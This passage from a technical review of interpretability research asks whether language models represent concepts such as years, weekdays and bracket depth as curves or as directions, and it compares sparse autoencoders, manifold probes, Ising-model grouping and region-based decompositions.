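Heavy tiling should also produce many nearly parallel directions in the dictionary. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few directions with a cosine near 1 to their nearest neighbour. In one SAE, they checked the pairs with cosines above 0.97 and found that one member of each pair was never active. Circles tiled by 24 directions are therefore unlikely to be common in these SAEs, but circles tiled by eight could still be common, because their neighbouring directions have a cosine of only 0.71.

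### What SAEs do with known curves

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve that needs $k$ dimensions. In capture, the same $k$ or so directions reconstruct every point. In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch of the curve, and the directions are rarely active together. In dilution, many overlapping directions share each stretch, and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

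To measure capture, they choose dictionary directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explains the most remaining variance in the concept's activations. They keep the first $n$, set the others to zero and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat m_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2}$$

where $m_j$ is the concept's contribution to activation $j$, $\hat m_j$ is its reconstruction and $\bar m$ is the average contribution. Capture means that $R^2$ is close to 1 at $n = k$.

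They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, $R^2$ kept rising well beyond $n = k$ before it levelled off. They therefore conclude that SAEs dilute the curves, preserving them but scattering them over many partly redundant directions.

The measure is easier to interpret on artificial data, where the experimenter knows each manifold's contribution. In Llama, activations for prompts about one concept also vary for other reasons. For example, the sentence-length prompts come from Wikipedia and differ in topic as well as length. Unless the experimenter isolates the concept first, $R^2$ could rise slowly partly because the other variation takes many directions to capture.

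The individual directions are easier to interpret. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some directions that activate every ten years, following the last digit, and others that follow the decade. An analyst would probably label one of the last-digit directions "ends in 3" and miss that it belongs to a representation of time. For weekdays, the SAEs divided the space into one region per day, which is equally consistent with a tiled circle and with seven separate features.

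Bracket depth is a clearer case of tiling. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports that in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, over two thirds of the top SAE directions for bracket depth are selective (their peak activity is more than three times their average). One detects depth zero, one becomes steadily more active with depth, and others peak at particular depths. For indentation and table rows, only 2 to 10 of the top 20 directions are selective, and most of those detect the value zero.

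### Naming the concept but not the shape

SMDS can only compare shapes that the analyst lists. Alexander Modell's "Manifold Probe", from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs a value $z$ for each activation $x$ but no list of shapes. An ordinary linear probe predicts $z$ itself, whereas this one also searches for the function $f(z)$ that a linear map can predict best:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

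The function must have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise a constant function would be optimal. The last term penalises sharp bends. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It regresses the activations on each function $f_k$ to find the direction $u_k$ in which the activations vary with it, and the curve is $u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$. For dates on a flat ring, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine, so the probe would recover the circle without anyone having proposed one.

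Modell applied it to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year, but others were predictable too. The first five, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separate the decades, with a test $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. The functions of location separate many of the states, and the best one is more predictable than latitude or longitude.

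The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. But release years are correlated with musical style and film genre, which change over time, so part of the curve could represent genre.

Modell also steered the model by adding $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the end of a work's title, where $\phi(z)$ is the curve's point for year $z$. This raised the probability of release years near $z$. The effect was largest at layers 8 and 14 and absent from layer 20 onwards. The directions affect the answer, but the factor of 100 moves the activation far beyond the curve, so the result doesn't show that the model would respond the same way to positions on the curve itself.

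### Searching without a named concept

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reassemble curves from an SAE's dictionary. They record only whether each direction is active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures how directions $i$ and $j$ depend on each other after controlling for all the others. $J_{ij}$ is positive for directions that jointly span a curve, because they are active together, and negative for directions that are each active on a different part of it, because they exclude each other. Grouping directions by the absolute value of $J_{ij}$ should therefore find both kinds.

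The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one nobody had looked for, which follows the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a comparison of five ways to group directions, the Ising couplings separated three known concepts, but cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. This comparison used only three directions per concept. Bhalla and colleagues call such searches a workaround, because many directions respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

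Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, don't use an SAE at all. They divide the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with its own centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions of variation, the columns of $W_k$:

$$x = \mu_k + W_kz + \epsilon$$

$z$ gives the position within the region and $\epsilon$ is noise. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme such as film genres. Larger concepts often extend over several regions. A language model judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. These figures would be more informative if compared with the rates for randomly chosen regions.

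The regions are useful for changing a model's answers. In tests of isolating a place's continent, country or language, they did better than SAE directions in both models. In Gemma, the centres alone did about as well as the full regions on these tests. But in a multiple-choice task that depends on the position of the answer, using only the centres lowered Gemma's accuracy from 80% to 39%. This suggests that information lies both in which region an activation occupies and in its position within that region.

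But we can't tell from these regions how many features have a shape. The method gives every region ten directions by design and models each region as a Gaussian cloud, which can't distinguish a ring from a filled disc. It would cover a long curve with a chain of regions, much as an SAE covers one with a series of directions.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) comes closest to measuring how common these shapes are. Its autoencoders respond to products of linear functions of the activations, so a single feature can occupy several dimensions. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, five dimensions were enough to describe most features of one type, and the paper concludes that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated geometry. Another type of feature, trained on the same activations, consistently needed many dimensions. The measured dimension therefore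 depends heavily on the type of feature the autoencoder uses.

### The case for directions

A concept with two values has two centroids, and two points always lie on a line, so a single direction is enough to tell the values apart. Many concepts that people want to detect or control have only two values. Definitions in the newer work also include directions as the simplest case. Modell and colleagues call a feature atomic if it has a single value that is either present or absent, hierarchical if its values form a tree, and continuous if its values fill an interval or a larger space.

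Directions also remain competitive in practice. Shafran and colleagues found that steering models towards the centres of their regions worked better than steering along SAE directions in most settings. But ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, did better than both. The weakness of SAE steering may therefore come from how SAEs choose their directions.

Ma and Wolfinger keep the word "linear" but define a concept as a region. In a model's last step, token $j$ gets the score $W_j \cdot z + b_j$, where $z$ is the final activation. They show that the token with the highest score is also the one that minimises

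$$\lVert z - c_j\rVert^2 - \nu_j, \qquad c_j = \tfrac12 W_j, \quad \nu_j = b_j + \tfrac14\lVert W_j\rVert^2$$

since multiplying out the square leaves $\lVert z\rVert^2$ minus the score. The tokens thus divide the space into cells with flat walls, known as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. A concept is one cell, a category such as "pet" is a union of cells, and two concepts are linear if a flat boundary separates them.

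A flat boundary can separate any two cells, even in an untrained model, so this separation isn't evidence that training produced a linear representation. Testing categories is more informative, because each category is a union of cells, and a flat boundary may or may not separate two unions. The same test on centroids can distinguish shapes. If the centroids for the days of the week lie on a flat ring in calendar order, a straight line can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. If they form a simplex, a flat boundary can separate any group of days from the others.

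*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that discrete features and a continuous curve can sometimes describe the same mechanism equally well. The representation of character counts, for example, can be described as ten SAE features or as a single curve through six dimensions, so a count of "features" could give either ten or one.

### What a count would need

Counting shaped features requires first deciding when several directions make up one feature. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 directions, of which 1,000 cover 50 circles and the rest are separate features. Then 3% of the directions belong to shapes, but only 0.16% of the features are shapes. Weighting features by how often they occur or how much they affect the output would give different results again.

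Grouping features by the similarity of their directions can be misleading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost the same direction and still be readable by linear probes. For example, the directions $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but the probe $(0.5, 5)$ gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The paper also proves that this can't happen if the directions and probes all have lengths near 1, because different features must then be nearly perpendicular. A count based on cosines therefore needs evidence about how later layers read the features.

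The features also have to come from ordinary text rather than a list of promising concepts. One could sample features at random from a dictionary, group those with related directions, and measure each group's dimension and shape on new text. Repeating this with several dictionaries, layers and models would show how much the answer depends on the method.

Two checks would reveal the method's errors. The first is to add artificial circles, lines and simplexes to real activations and count how many of each the method finds. Bhalla and colleagues did a similar test with purely artificial data. The second is to run the method on random sequences in which only neighbours are similar and count how often it reports a curve that PCA created. None of these searches combines a representative sample with both checks, so the proportion of shaped features is still unknown, even for a single layer of one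 model.
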